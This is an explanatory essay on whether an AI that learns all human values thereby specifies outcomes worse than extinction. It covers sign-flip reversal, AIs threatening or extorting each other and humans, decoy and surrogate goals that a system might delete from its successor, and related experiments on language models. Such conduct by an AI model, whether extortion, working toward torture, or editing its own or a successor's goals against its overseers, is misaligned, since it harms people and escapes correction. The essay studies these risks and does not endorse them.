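# Does learning all human values also specify the worst outcomes?

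## Value learning and outcomes worse than extinction

Value learning is a family of artificial intelligence methods for inferring what people care about, so that a machine can act on it. Researchers turned to it because explicit instructions tend to leave out some of what people want. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) gives the example of an extremely capable system whose only goal is to cure cancer. That goal does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. The programmers wanted neither, but to forbid such actions by hand, they would have to think of every one in advance. A system that learned its goals from people might also learn which actions they would forbid.

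Human values include what people dread, and some of what they dread is worse than death. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argued that a system that had learned all human values would therefore have the information needed to work out which outcomes humans would consider worst. He took this as a reason not to have an early advanced AI try to learn all human values.

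### Putting numbers on outcomes

A value function, V for short, is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes people value more. Economists and decision theorists mostly say "utility function" for the same thing. Here is a very small one, with only four outcomes in it:

| Outcome | V |
|---|---|
| Flourishing: humanity does very well for a very long time | 10 |
| Ordinary life: things go on much as they do now | 1 |
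| Extinction: everyone dies quickly | 0 |
| Lasting torture: people stay alive, in agony, for a very long time | −100 |

The numbers are illustrative and have not been measured. Setting extinction at zero is only a convenience that gives every worse outcome a negative value.

Utility numbers partly just rank outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard conditions for ranking outcomes by preference. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the person prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if preferring x to y and y to z means preferring x to z. If a person's preferences over a list of outcomes meet both conditions, there is a function U for which U(x) > U(y) exactly when the person prefers x to y. Any rescaling that keeps the order, such as doubling or cubing every number, represents the same preferences equally well.

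When outcomes are uncertain, the size of the gaps between their values also matters, so how bad the worst outcome is can change what a system chooses. The usual rule is to multiply each value by its probability and add up the results, which gives the expected value. A gamble with a 99% chance of ordinary life and a 1% chance of lasting torture has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. This is slightly below the value of extinction, so a system that followed this V strictly would choose certain extinction over the gamble. If lasting torture were valued at −10 instead of −100, the order of the four outcomes would stay the same, but the gamble would be worth 0.89 and the system would choose it over extinction.

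The minimum of V is the outcome that V ranks lowest, here lasting torture. Finding it takes nothing beyond the order: anyone with the full ranking can read off the bottom as easily as the top. (Over an endless range of outcomes there may be no lowest one, because some longer or crueller torture always ranks below the last. "The minimum" then loosely means the region far down, which is bad enough.)

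All of this assumes that there is a single V to write down, and that is a large assumption. People disagree with each other, contradict themselves and have no settled view about most of what could happen. Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, starts from the complaint that no satisfactory definition of human values exists, and argues that the standard concept of preference will not do as one. (He also uses "value function" in another sense, from the theory of reinforcement learning, where it belongs to the machinery by which a brain or a program learns from reward. V here always means a rating of outcomes.)

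People who write about learning all human values know that this is an ideal. Arbital's *Total alignment*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an agent with "full coverage" of the intended goals, meaning that it captures every distinction people make, or should make, between good and bad outcomes. *What is ambitious value learning?* treats learning such a V as a way to define what an AI system should do, and allows "hopelessly impractical schemes", such as those that assume infinite computing power. A complete V is best taken as a limiting case, but its properties still matter because methods that aim for it would presumably come to share them as they got closer.

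### How a machine could learn V

Soares compares the problem to recognising cats. Nobody can write a rule that picks out cats in a video, but programmers can train a system on examples until it finds a workable rule itself. A value learner would do something similar with outcomes instead of images. The examples it needs come mostly from what people do, which of two things they choose, and what labels they attach.

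Learning from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward, which is a score for what the system does, and the system learns behaviour that earns a high score. The inverse method starts from behaviour, such as a person driving a car, and infers a reward that would explain it. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) notes in its review of the field that good demonstrations are slow and hard to produce. This is one reason many researchers ask people to compare two attempts at a task and pick the better one.

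A simple formula connects choices to values. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats demonstrations, comparisons and even a press of the emergency stop button as choices from a set of options, where the probability of choosing option c is proportional to exp(β · r(c)). Here r(c) is the reward of the option and β says how reliably the person picks the better one. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the better option wins nearly every time. For two options x and y, with V in the place of r, this comes to

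P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (V(x) − V(y)))).

Suppose β is 0.1 and the choice is between flourishing (10) and ordinary life (1). The difference is 9, so the formula gives a probability of about 71% for choosing flourishing. A learner applies the formula in reverse. If people pick flourishing 71 times in 100, it infers that β times the difference in value is about 0.9. Only differences enter the formula, so comparisons alone cannot determine where zero lies on the value scale.

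A reader who commented on Arbital's copy of Yudkowsky's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* could not see how to learn what people value without learning just as much about what they disvalue. The reader argued that finding out whether someone values not being in pain requires comparing it with being in pain. This seems right about comparisons, though what a learner finds out still depends on which comparisons people make for it.

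The third source is labels. A person labels a single case "good", "okay" or "bad", or gives it a score. Soares imagines a training set with real cases of happy people, rated high, and real cases of pointless suffering, rated low. He worries that the simplest rule that fits such data may be that human-shaped things which proclaim their happiness are very valuable, and that the system might then build cheap mechanical dolls that do so. That worry isn't about suffering, but his example also shows how naturally the bottom of the scale gets into the data, because anyone who sets out to teach a machine what is good will want to show it some things that are bad.

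Developers often train a separate model, called a reward model, on human judgements so that it can score outputs. They then train the model they want to use with those scores. A reward model is a limited kind of value function, since it typically rates answers to questions or attempts at a task rather than futures for humanity. Mazeika and colleagues warn against confusing the reward model with whatever values the model trained on its scores ends up with. The scores shape that second model during training, but they don't necessarily become its goals.

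None of these sources contains much about the outcomes that matter most here. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, observes that people care about much more than they can show through their actions, so an AI has to predict the rest of their values from a limited sample. He thinks it can, because human values are rationally connected and some can be inferred from others. Nobody has ever chosen between the extinction of humanity and its lasting torture, so a system that ranked the two would have to generalise, perhaps from how people act when a relative is dying in pain, or from what they have written.

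### Worse than extinction

Most discussion of catastrophe from AI concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Yudkowsky uses the narrower term hyperexistential risk for the risk that an AI produces an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. The paperclips come from a stock example of a machine that turns all available matter into paperclips because that is the only goal it was given. In the table, hyperexistential risk is the risk of an outcome below zero.

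A machine can cause extinction without its goal having anything to do with people. The paperclip maker has no use for human misery. It kills people for the matter they are made of, and once they are dead nobody is left to suffer. Yudkowsky thinks most simple goals would end this way. His example of an outcome worse than extinction is Harlan Ellison's 1967 short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a computer has wiped out humanity except for five people, whom it keeps alive to torment. Yudkowsky argues that a machine must want or single out particular outcomes of very low value to produce something like this, and that these outcomes are so few that most goals would not lead to them by chance. The contrast is probably less clean than the two examples suggest, since a machine might also produce suffering as a by-product of some other goal, but it explains why someone would worry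 about a description of those outcomes.

Calling an outcome "worse than death" is a value judgement. Some people hold that any life is better than none, and they would put a different number in the row with −100. Yudkowsky's argument requires only that some possible outcomes rank below extinction by the standards the machine has learned, whatever their exact scores.

### Knowing, holding and pursuing

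The claim that a system might bring about what people dread needs much more support than the fact that it has learned what they dread. This gap is easy to overlook, and most of the disagreement is about it.

Language models can easily learn what people value and dread. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could predict the average ratings that 555 Americans gave to 555 everyday scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church, on a scale of appropriateness from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, came closer to the averages than any of the participants did. The test favoured the model somewhat, since it was asked to predict the average while each person gave their own rating. It also made some odd mistakes, such as predicting 2.73 for reading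 in church, which people rated 6.43. The scenarios were all harmless, but a model that has learned from text how Americans feel about laughing at a job interview has surely also learned that people dread torture, which is, if anything, better documented.

Here, a system holds information only if the information is stored in a goal representation, where it steers what the system pursues. Soares sketches a system with two parts: a model of the world that predicts what each action would lead to, and a method for rating the predicted outcomes. The second part is the goal representation, and the system takes the action whose outcome has the best rating. A paperclip maker of this design might know a great deal about torture, but that knowledge would be in its model of the world, and its ratings would still be about paperclips. A system that ran on the V in the table would have the −100 among its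 ratings. Yudkowsky calls information in that position "goal-valent".

A system can contain a description of the worst outcome without pursuing it. A system that assigns torture a value of −100 and works as intended avoids torture more carefully than one that has the same information but gives torture no weight. The first system would bring about the worst outcome only if something went wrong, such as an error that reversed its goal. Yudkowsky is concerned that less has to go wrong for a system that contains a description of the worst outcome than for one that doesn't.

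Understanding a goal is different from having it. Soares points out that humans learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and did not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. Language models show a similar gap. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models stories in which someone witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. It asked whether reporting the crime is right, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. The models predicted that people often keep quiet, above all to protect those close to them, but their answers about what they would do themselves stayed close to what they had called right. They described human loyalty without following it in their stated choices, though the experiment did not test whether they would actually report anyone.

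In language models, knowing values is harder to distinguish from holding them than in Soares's sketch, because the models have no separate part that rates outcomes. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that in three open models the internal signal that a request is harmful is distinct from the one that produces a refusal. This suggests that knowledge can be separate from what drives behaviour in language models too. However, Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from 500 descriptions, and the larger models' choices fitted a single utility function fairly well. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes were circular (x preferred to y, y to z, and z to x). These choices look like a ranking of states of the world, but a ranking fitted to stated choices may not be what steers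 the model when it acts.

Writers on AI disagree about how readily an AI comes to pursue a concept it knows. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that no one knows how to train an AI to dependably pursue one chosen concept out of all those it has. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay replying to the book, grants that an AI can know what "harmlessness" means without being moved by it, but suggests that it may matter that current systems acquire such concepts so early in training. The dispute is about good concepts, but it also bears on bad ones. If developers cannot reliably make a system pursue a concept it has, a system that merely knows about torture is less of a worry too.

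### Two claims and the evidence for them

Yudkowsky's page makes two claims that can be tested separately. He argues that learning all human values also specifies the worst outcomes, and that this makes a system more dangerous. He suggests more tentatively that a task-directed AI (one built to carry out limited tasks that its operators set) might avoid the problem if it learned from people who gave the same "bad" label to death and to everything worse.

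Different parts of this question call for different kinds of evidence. A complete V fixes its own minimum almost by definition, and thought experiments and formal results can show what follows from that. What a learner can recover from a set of labels is a statistical question, and experiments can check the answer on real models. Whether a system's goal can end up reversed is partly an engineering question, and the evidence includes both reported cases and deliberate attempts. There is no data on the last step, from a small reversed model to a machine that could torment a whole population. Nobody has built a system that holds anything like a complete V, so any probability someone gives for that step rests on expert judgement.

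## The argument that a full value model also identifies the worst outcomes

Yudkowsky frames his argument in terms of a design space, where each point is a possible AI design and two designs are close together if a small change would turn one into the other. He thinks the first advanced AI should be far from any design that would bring about an outcome worse than extinction, a principle he calls hyperexistential separation. The principle is meant for designers who believe their system works but aren't certain of it, which presumably includes anyone who builds advanced AI early and in a hurry. His main example of a design that violates the principle is a system that contains an exact copy of V.

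### Reversal

Multiplying every number in the table of four outcomes by −1 puts lasting torture at the top with 100 and flourishing at the bottom with −10. A system that used the reversed numbers would seek torture as skillfully as it once avoided it, because its knowledge of the world and its ability to plan would be intact. Most faults don't have this effect. For example, a fault that scrambles a system's predictions will probably just make it bad at everything.

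Yudkowsky concludes that a system that maximises V is close in design space to one that minimises it. He refers to an "obvious metric" but doesn't define one, and the distance between the two systems depends on the metric. Sign errors have happened in real training runs, on a small scale. But a large program has many signs, and reversing any one of them would usually not reverse the program's goal. For example, some learning systems get a small bonus for trying things they haven't tried before. If that bonus were reversed, the system would avoid anything new, which would make it useless and perhaps harmless.

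### Threats

Threats could lead to the minimum of V without any bug in the system. Suppose a system that runs on V controls something another agent wants, and the agent threatens to do something terrible unless the system hands it over. The world currently scores 10 on V, and giving in would lower that to 8. The system estimates a 10% chance that the agent would carry out the threat if refused. If the threat is extinction, which scores 0, refusing lowers the expected score by 0.1 × 10 = 1 and giving in lowers it by 2, so the system refuses. If the threat is lasting torture, which scores -100, refusing lowers the expected score by 0.1 × 110 = 11, so the system gives in. Anyone who knows V can do this calculation, so a threatener would threaten the outcome with the lowest score.

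The worst case is a threat that fails, because the threatener may carry it out to show that it meant it. This could happen if the system refuses or the two sides misjudge each other. Yudkowsky raises this worry about systems that are not immune to extortion. One kind of immunity would be a fixed policy of never giving in, so that nobody gains by making threats. However, the threatener may have a fixed policy too. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that each commit a successor to demanding 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done, which leaves both stuck with demands that add up to 120%.

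Baumann suggests in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) that if a system that controls money or other resources has inferred what humans prefer, another AI might try to extort it by threatening to do whatever would most effectively violate those preferences. Kumar and Garrabrant make a similar point in the 2019 post *Thoughts on Human Models*, arguing that once a system cares about an accurate record of human values, those values become a target for anyone who wants leverage over it. Nobody has seen advanced AIs extort each other like this, so the case rests on reasoning about incentives. But it applies even if nothing has gone wrong with the system's goal, and a system that learned V perfectly would be the most exposed to such threats.

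### Narrow targets

Keeping a distance doesn't work for ordinary existential catastrophe. Yudkowsky thinks any AI powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close in design to one that would destroy it, since removing its internal limits would be enough to make it destructive. He compares it to a calculator that adds 17 and 17, which is very close in design to one that gives −34. Nobody worries much about that, because engineers try to prevent the errors that would turn one into the other. He thinks preventing such errors is probably the best anyone can do about extinction.

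Outcomes worse than extinction seem to him a much smaller target, so designers might be able to avoid them altogether. He writes that they are narrow special cases, "or at least it seems this way and we sure hope ...". They are probably a wider target for designs that aim at human values than for most other designs, which would support his advice. A botched attempt to make paperclips ends in paperclips or in nothing much, whereas a botched attempt to make people happy still leaves a machine doing things to people's minds, and more of the ways for that to go wrong involve suffering.

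The stakes are also why he cares about very small probabilities. With the illustrative numbers, replacing flourishing with extinction loses 10 points and replacing it with lasting torture loses 110. A 1-in-1,000 chance of torture is an expected loss of 0.11, slightly more than the 0.10 from a 1-in-100 chance of extinction. At those values, a designer should accept up to eleven times as much added risk of extinction to remove a given risk of torture. Someone who puts torture at −10 would accept only up to twice as much. So whether to leave human values out of an early AI depends partly on how bad the worst outcomes are and how much harder it is to make an AI safe without those values.

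### A goal of learning everything

Nobody is going to write out V by hand. A more realistic design would have a goal like "learn all human values, then act on them", and it might contain no ratings of outcomes when first switched on. Yudkowsky argues that it would have the same problem, because a goal with all the information needed to identify V also has all the information needed to identify V's minimum. A reversed version would learn what people value just as thoroughly and then do the opposite.

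The argument requires a model of all human values. A system could learn in detail which good outcomes people prefer without learning anything about how they rank the terrible ones, and the inference would then fail. Yudkowsky's tentative exception for coarse labels relies on this possibility. The argument therefore applies in full only to ambitious value learning, because a program that learns which films someone likes does not learn the worst thing that could happen to them.

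### A harmless worst outcome

An obvious repair is to make the system rate something harmless as even worse than torture. Yudkowsky considers adding a second term, W, which treats writing a certain meaningless number on a piece of paper as the worst possible event. (The number is the output of SHA256, a standard scrambling function, for the word "Nopenopenope", plus 17.) The system then uses U = V + W. Suppose a universe in which all available matter has become such paper gets −200 from W. It gets 0 from V, because everyone in it is dead.

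| Outcome | V | W | U = V + W | All of U reversed | Only V reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 10 | 0 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Ordinary life | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lasting torture | −100 | 0 | −100 | 100 | 100 |
| Universe of paper | 0 | −200 | −200 | 200 | −200 |

If an error reverses all of U, paper scores 200 and torture only 100, so the system makes paper. Everyone dies, but nobody is tortured, and the result is no worse than that of an ordinary paperclip maximizer. Someone who studied U to make a threat would also threaten to make paper.

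The table overstates how well the decoy works, because it treats paper and torture as alternatives when a reversed system could produce both. Suppose that tormenting everyone now alive took only a thousandth of the matter within the system's reach. The system could do that and turn the rest into paper, scoring 100 + 0.999 × 200 = 299.8, compared with 200 for paper alone. To rule this out, a thousandth of the paper would have to be worth more than 100 to the reversed system, so the whole universe of paper would need a rating below −100,000. These figures are also invented, but they show that the decoy works only if the reversed system scores higher by turning each bit of matter into paper than by using it for torture.

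Yudkowsky rejects the decoy for a different reason. He argues that a capable system would have a motive to remove it. Suppose the system is designing its successor and estimates a 1-in-1,000 chance that the successor's goal will be reversed. If the successor keeps W, a reversal leads to paper, which the system rates at −200, for an expected value of −0.2. If the successor lacks W, a reversal leads to torture, which the system rates at −100, for an expected value of −0.1. The system therefore does better without W by its own ratings, but worse by V, which is what people care about. Yudkowsky calls such a goal reflectively inconsistent, meaning that a system that examined it would want to change it. A commenter on his page pointed out that the same reasoning applies to V, since a system that saw a risk of reversal or blackmail would also have a reason to delete torture from its successor's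 goal.

He proposes picking an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway over the history of the universe. A successor without W would do nothing to prevent it. If the loss from those natural occurrences would be greater than the 0.1 the system saves by deleting W, it keeps W. The weight of W also has to be low enough that the system spends only a little effort on preventing the event and doesn't neglect everything in V, but it has to be enormous to crowd out torture after a reversal. Both might be possible if the event were extremely easy to prevent, but nobody has shown how to find such an event.

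The last column of the table shows another gap, which a forum commenter pointed out. If the error reverses V before W is added, torture scores 100 and paper still scores −200, so the decoy gives no protection. This could plausibly happen if V came from a reward model and W from a separate piece of code, because a mistake in handling the reward model's output would reverse V but not W. If the reward model itself were trained to rate the decoy lowest, that mistake would reverse the decoy's score too.

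### Surrogate goals

Baumann's proposal is very similar, but he designed it to deal with threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work at the organisation in 2016, Baumann coined the name "surrogate goals" in 2017, and Yudkowsky independently arrived at something similar.

Baumann imagines Alice, who wants money but cares even more about staying alive, and Bob, who threatens to kill her unless she pays. Alice changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing any platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. Bob can now threaten to make such a sphere instead of killing her. Alice may still pay, because her new goal makes the sphere horrendous to her. But if she refuses and Bob carries out the threat, he only makes a sphere, and she stays alive.

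This works only if Bob believes that Alice's goal really has changed. Threatening to make the sphere should also be about as easy for him as the original threat, since he would otherwise prefer one of them or make threats more often. He might also threaten murder and the sphere together, so Baumann suggests making larger spheres worse for Alice without limit, in the hope that anyone who wants more leverage will threaten a larger sphere instead. In a later post, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann lists private information as an obstacle, because in most settings at least one side doesn't know exactly how attractive each threat is.

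Baumann accepts that the changed agent has a motive to drop its surrogate goal, but he doesn't think this defeats the proposal. The agent could care about keeping its new goal for its own sake, though he admits in a footnote that it is unclear how to build such a commitment. He also points to agents that follow updateless decision theory, which settle on the best policy for all situations instead of choosing afresh each time. Such an agent could have a policy of taking sphere threats seriously and would not need to edit its goal. This seems a good answer for threats, but it doesn't help with reversal, because the agent's real goal is still V, and maximizing minus V would still produce torture.

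Baumann relays a question about reversal from Robert Miles, who asked whether any utility function gives good results when maximised without giving bad ones when minimised. Stuart Armstrong answered that one could choose two excellent outcomes, value one at 1 and the other at −1, and give everything else 0. A reversed system would then aim for the second excellent outcome instead of the first. But ordinary life, extinction and torture would all get 0, so a system maximising this function would choose a gamble with a 1% chance of the first excellent outcome and a 99% chance of lasting torture over the certainty of ordinary life.

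Surrogate goals are the only part of this debate that researchers have tested on language models. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens an AI agent's owner, for example by threatening to spend $100 on negative advertising. In a second version of each scenario, the threat is to burn the same amount of money. They wanted the agent to give in to money-burning threats exactly as often as it originally gave in to the harmful ones. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old models.

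Telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked badly. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired responses, worked best. A method with three separate prompts came a close second. The model first checks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, then translates it into the ordinary threat, and finally responds to the translation. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so often that only 55 of its 101 scenarios gave usable answers. A surrogate goal can also affect decisions unrelated to threats, though careful methods keep the effect small. When Oesterheld and colleagues tried 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for other reasons, the three-prompt method changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1–5%, and fine-tuning by about 9%.

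These results suggest that developers can get a model to respond to a harmless threat as it would to a harmful one. The experiments had no opponent who could choose between threats, so they don't show whether a real threatener would switch to the harmless one. They provide even less evidence about reversal. In the three-prompt method, the surrogate goal is in the surrounding code, and the prompt that produces the final decision doesn't mention it. If an error reversed that model's values, the surrogate goal would not prevent the harm.

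DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. He worries that developers might accidentally rule them out by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. A developer who locks a system's goal to keep it from deleting a decoy also stops it from adopting a surrogate goal later, when it might need one.

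### The 2022 restatement

Yudkowsky came back to his principle in a work of fiction, *Mad investor chaos and the woman of asmodeus*, which features a world called dath ilan. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* explains that dath ilan has plans for building a limited AI in an emergency, with every safeguard its people have thought of. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022), Yudkowsky describes the list of safeguards he was writing for the story as principles for a "Bounded Thing" that does a single task without destroying the world. The list is about corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI lets people correct it or switch it off.

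One item is "design-space anti-optimization separation", the principle that the machine must not be near anything in design space that could work against its operators' true utility function. The reasons, a flipped sign or successful blackmail, are the same as in 2017. The people of dath ilan also plan to keep the machine from modelling other minds in detail, which ought to stop blackmail by itself, and to protect against sign flips. They still leave V out in case both safeguards fail. The story offers no new evidence for the principle, but it newly presents it as one of several layers of protection, which makes it look more reasonable.

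It also attributes the closeness of the two machines to shared knowledge. A machine that maximises the true utility function already has the information needed to minimise it and lacks only the goal of doing so. If shared knowledge makes the machines close, leaving V out of the goal may not be enough.

### Knowledge the system will acquire anyway

A capable AI will learn what people dread even if no one asks it to. Language models have surely learned this from text already, and any system that could plan around people would need this knowledge to predict what they will do. So keeping it out of the AI's goal seems to achieve nothing.

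The best reply is that a reversal changes the sign of a system's ratings but not its knowledge. Suppose a system rates bridge designs and also has a lot of information about torture. If its ratings were reversed, it would look for terrible bridges, which might kill people, but it would have no reason to torment anyone. Yudkowsky does overstate his case when he writes that a task-directed AI of the kind he recommends would not contain the information needed to compute outcomes worse than death. An AI with much knowledge of people would have that information somewhere in its model of the world, but its goal would not refer to those outcomes.

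How much that helps depends on what the goal refers to. "Do what the operators would want" is a short goal with no ratings of torture in it, but it relies on the system's knowledge of the operators, and so does its reverse. A task-directed AI needs to understand its instructions, so its designers may find it hard to exclude every such reference. This may be harder still in language models, where goal and knowledge are hard to tell apart. West and Aydin (2024) argue more generally in *The AI Alignment Paradox* that the better developers align a model with human values, the easier they may make it for others to turn the model against those values.

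Knowledge of human values can also be dangerous when an AI's goal has nothing to do with people. A paperclip maker that wanted something from humanity could threaten people with what they fear most, which it could work out from its model of the world alone. Keeping V out of its goal wouldn't prevent this, though it would stop others from blackmailing the AI with threats of human suffering.

Kumar and Garrabrant go further and would like more research on AI that doesn't model humans. They expect a system's behaviour to depend on its knowledge, and they expect bugs to change that dependence in unintended ways. They think the very worst outcomes depend on information about humans, so a system with less of it is safer whatever the bug is. This answers the objection by denying that the system has to have the knowledge. The dath ilan list has a similar principle, and another that a machine should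 figure out only what it needs for its task.

Kumar and Garrabrant admit at length that a system that doesn't model humans may not be much use. It's hard to see how a machine could design a new city's transport system without a model of the passengers. Even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever set them. And if a machine could prove theorems or build things atom by atom without knowing anything about people, someone would still have to work out how to use those abilities to bring about a better future. They thought an AI trained in an artificial virtual world would be much less likely to form models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Since they wrote, AI development has mostly taken the second route, and today's leading systems learn from human text.

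Restricting what a system knows is practical for some narrow work, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, which doesn't require knowing what people fear. It doesn't work for value learning, because a value learner has to study people. Keeping dangerous information out of the goal is therefore a more useful answer to the objection than keeping it out of the machine, though it doesn't prevent blackmail by the machine and works only if designers can control what the goal refers to. Kumar and Garrabrant think a project should decide early whether its AI will model humans at all, because an AI that does so needs to do it very well.

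## How close a value function is to its negative

Yudkowsky places a system that maximises V near one that minimises it, but he never says how to measure the distance. One way is to use the length of the shortest instructions that would turn one into the other.

The description length of an object, or its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has a very short program ("print 0 a million times"), while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. In *Information Distance*, Bennett, Gács and colleagues (2010) extend the idea to pairs of objects. They write K(y|x) for the length of the shortest program that outputs y given x as input, and argue that the most natural distance between x and y is the larger of K(y|x) and K(x|y). The choice of programming language changes these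 lengths by at most a fixed amount.

A program for V might be enormous, since it has to rate every outcome. A program for −V needs only that program and an instruction to multiply the result by −1. If V took a billion bits to write down and the instruction took 20, then −V would take at most 1,000,000,020. The same instruction turns −V back into V, so the distance between them is tiny however complicated V is. The goal of a paperclip maker is much further from V, because although adding it to V takes little more than a definition of a paperclip, writing V given only that goal takes nearly as many bits as writing V from scratch.

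By this measure Yudkowsky is right, but every value function is this close to its negative, including one that counts paperclips. V is also just as close to 2V and V + 1, which would lead a system to exactly the same actions as V.

Another way to measure the distance between V and −V is to count the changes needed to turn one into the other. Suppose V is a neural network whose last step is a weighted sum of 4,096 signals. Reversing it from the inside requires changing the sign of all 4,096 weights, which random damage would practically never do. But a programmer could do it with one line of code, or get the same effect by misplacing a minus sign in the code that reads the network's output. V and −V are therefore close when measured by code edits, though they may be far apart when measured by hardware faults.

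### From V to its minimum

A short program can also use V to find the worst outcome on a list. It rates the outcomes one at a time and keeps the lowest-rated one so far. With the four outcomes in the earlier table, it would start with flourishing (10), replace it with ordinary life (1), then with extinction (0), and end with lasting torture (−100). Reversing one comparison makes the program find the best outcome instead.

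This doesn't work in reverse, because someone who knows only that lasting torture ranks lowest cannot reconstruct V. *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) uses this kind of asymmetry to explain why the length of a one-way program is a poor measure of distance. A very short program turns any string into the empty string, but a long random string is not close to the empty string in any ordinary sense. So V and its minimum are not really close to each other. Yudkowsky's argument needs only the direction from V to the minimum, which requires only a short program.

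The distance defined by Bennett and colleagues measures program length. They stress that it ignores computing time, and a short program can take very long to run. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe an outcome, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 possible outcomes, and a computer that rated a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to rate them all. A description of V therefore determines which outcome is worst but doesn't make that outcome easy to find.

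A system that acts on V has to solve this problem anyway, since it can't find good outcomes by checking every possible one. It needs shortcuts, such as starting with a rough plan and improving it step by step. A general-purpose search works on any function it is given, so if it is given −V, it will look for terrible outcomes. Shortcuts that a system has learned from experience might transfer less well. A chess program that has learned which moves tend to win would probably play clumsily at first if it had to force its opponent to checkmate it. This clumsiness offers some protection, but not much if the system can learn.

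### The same behaviour fits both signs

Nobody can write V down, so a learner has to infer it from evidence such as what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behaviour is enough on its own to tell whether a person wants something or its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward R and a planner p. The reward gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1, so it is a small-scale value function. The planner turns a reward into behaviour, and it includes all of the person's good judgement, biases and mistakes. The learner has to find a p and an R for which p(R) = π, where π is the person's behaviour. To make the task as easy as they can, Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the learner already knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

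They then define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R). This planner reverses whatever reward it gets and then plans as p would. If it gets a reward that is already reversed, the two reversals cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

Take a woman at a hot stove who can touch the hotplate or leave it alone, and who leaves it alone.

| Explanation | Reward for touching | Reward for leaving | How the planner chooses | Predicted action |
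|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p, R) | −1 | 1 | Takes the higher reward | Leaves it alone |
| (−p, −R) | 1 | −1 | Takes the lower reward | Leaves it alone |

Both explanations correctly describe what she does. But a machine that took the reward from the second row and pursued it competently on her behalf would press her hand onto the hotplate. Together, −p and −R are only an odd way of describing someone who avoids burns. Similarly, engineers often minimise a "cost" instead of maximising a reward, which causes problems only if someone mixes up the two conventions.

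Allowing for random mistakes doesn't help distinguish a value function from its negative. The earlier example of choices between flourishing and ordinary life showed only that β times the difference in value was about 0.9. That fits a β of −0.1 and a difference of −9 just as well as a β of 0.1 and a difference of 9. Researchers normally rule out the negative values of β by assuming β is positive.

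Preferring the simpler explanation, as scientists do when two theories fit the same data, does not reliably separate a reward from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 2 starts from a "reasonable" pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgement about where the person is rational and where they are biased. It states that another pair of similar complexity fits the same behaviour and has the opposite reward, and that some "degenerate" pairs are simpler than the reasonable one. According to Proposition 4, which restates the part about the opposite reward, a pair with the reward −R has a description length comparable to that of the original in any reasonable programming language. The proof uses the double reversal, which adds only a short fixed instruction. The language has to be reasonable because someone could invent one in which the true pair is simply "0" and everything else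 is very long.

One of the degenerate pairs assigns zero reward to everything and has a planner that produces the observed behaviour anyway. It would describe the woman at the stove as someone who leaves hotplates alone and wants nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable pair must be more complex than this, because it has to include details such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They call this a conjecture, and it is the weaker part of the paper, because human behaviour is itself complicated and a complicated account of what people want might still be the shortest way to generate it. The result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on this conjecture.

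A rough calculation shows how much the sign could matter to a learner that relies on simplicity. Suppose it considers only V and −V, each with its matching planner, and halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit of length. If reversing both the values and the planner adds 5 bits, −V gets a thirty-second of V's weight, or about 3% of the total. Observing more behaviour never changes that share, because both explanations predict the same behaviour. A learner that maximises the weighted average then maximises 0.97V − 0.03V = 0.94V, which ranks everything exactly as V does. But suppose the programming language makes the reversed explanation one bit shorter than the original. Then −V gets two-thirds of the weight, the average becomes −V/3, and the learner always does the opposite of what people want. The choice of programming language could therefore determine whether the learner pursues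 V or −V.

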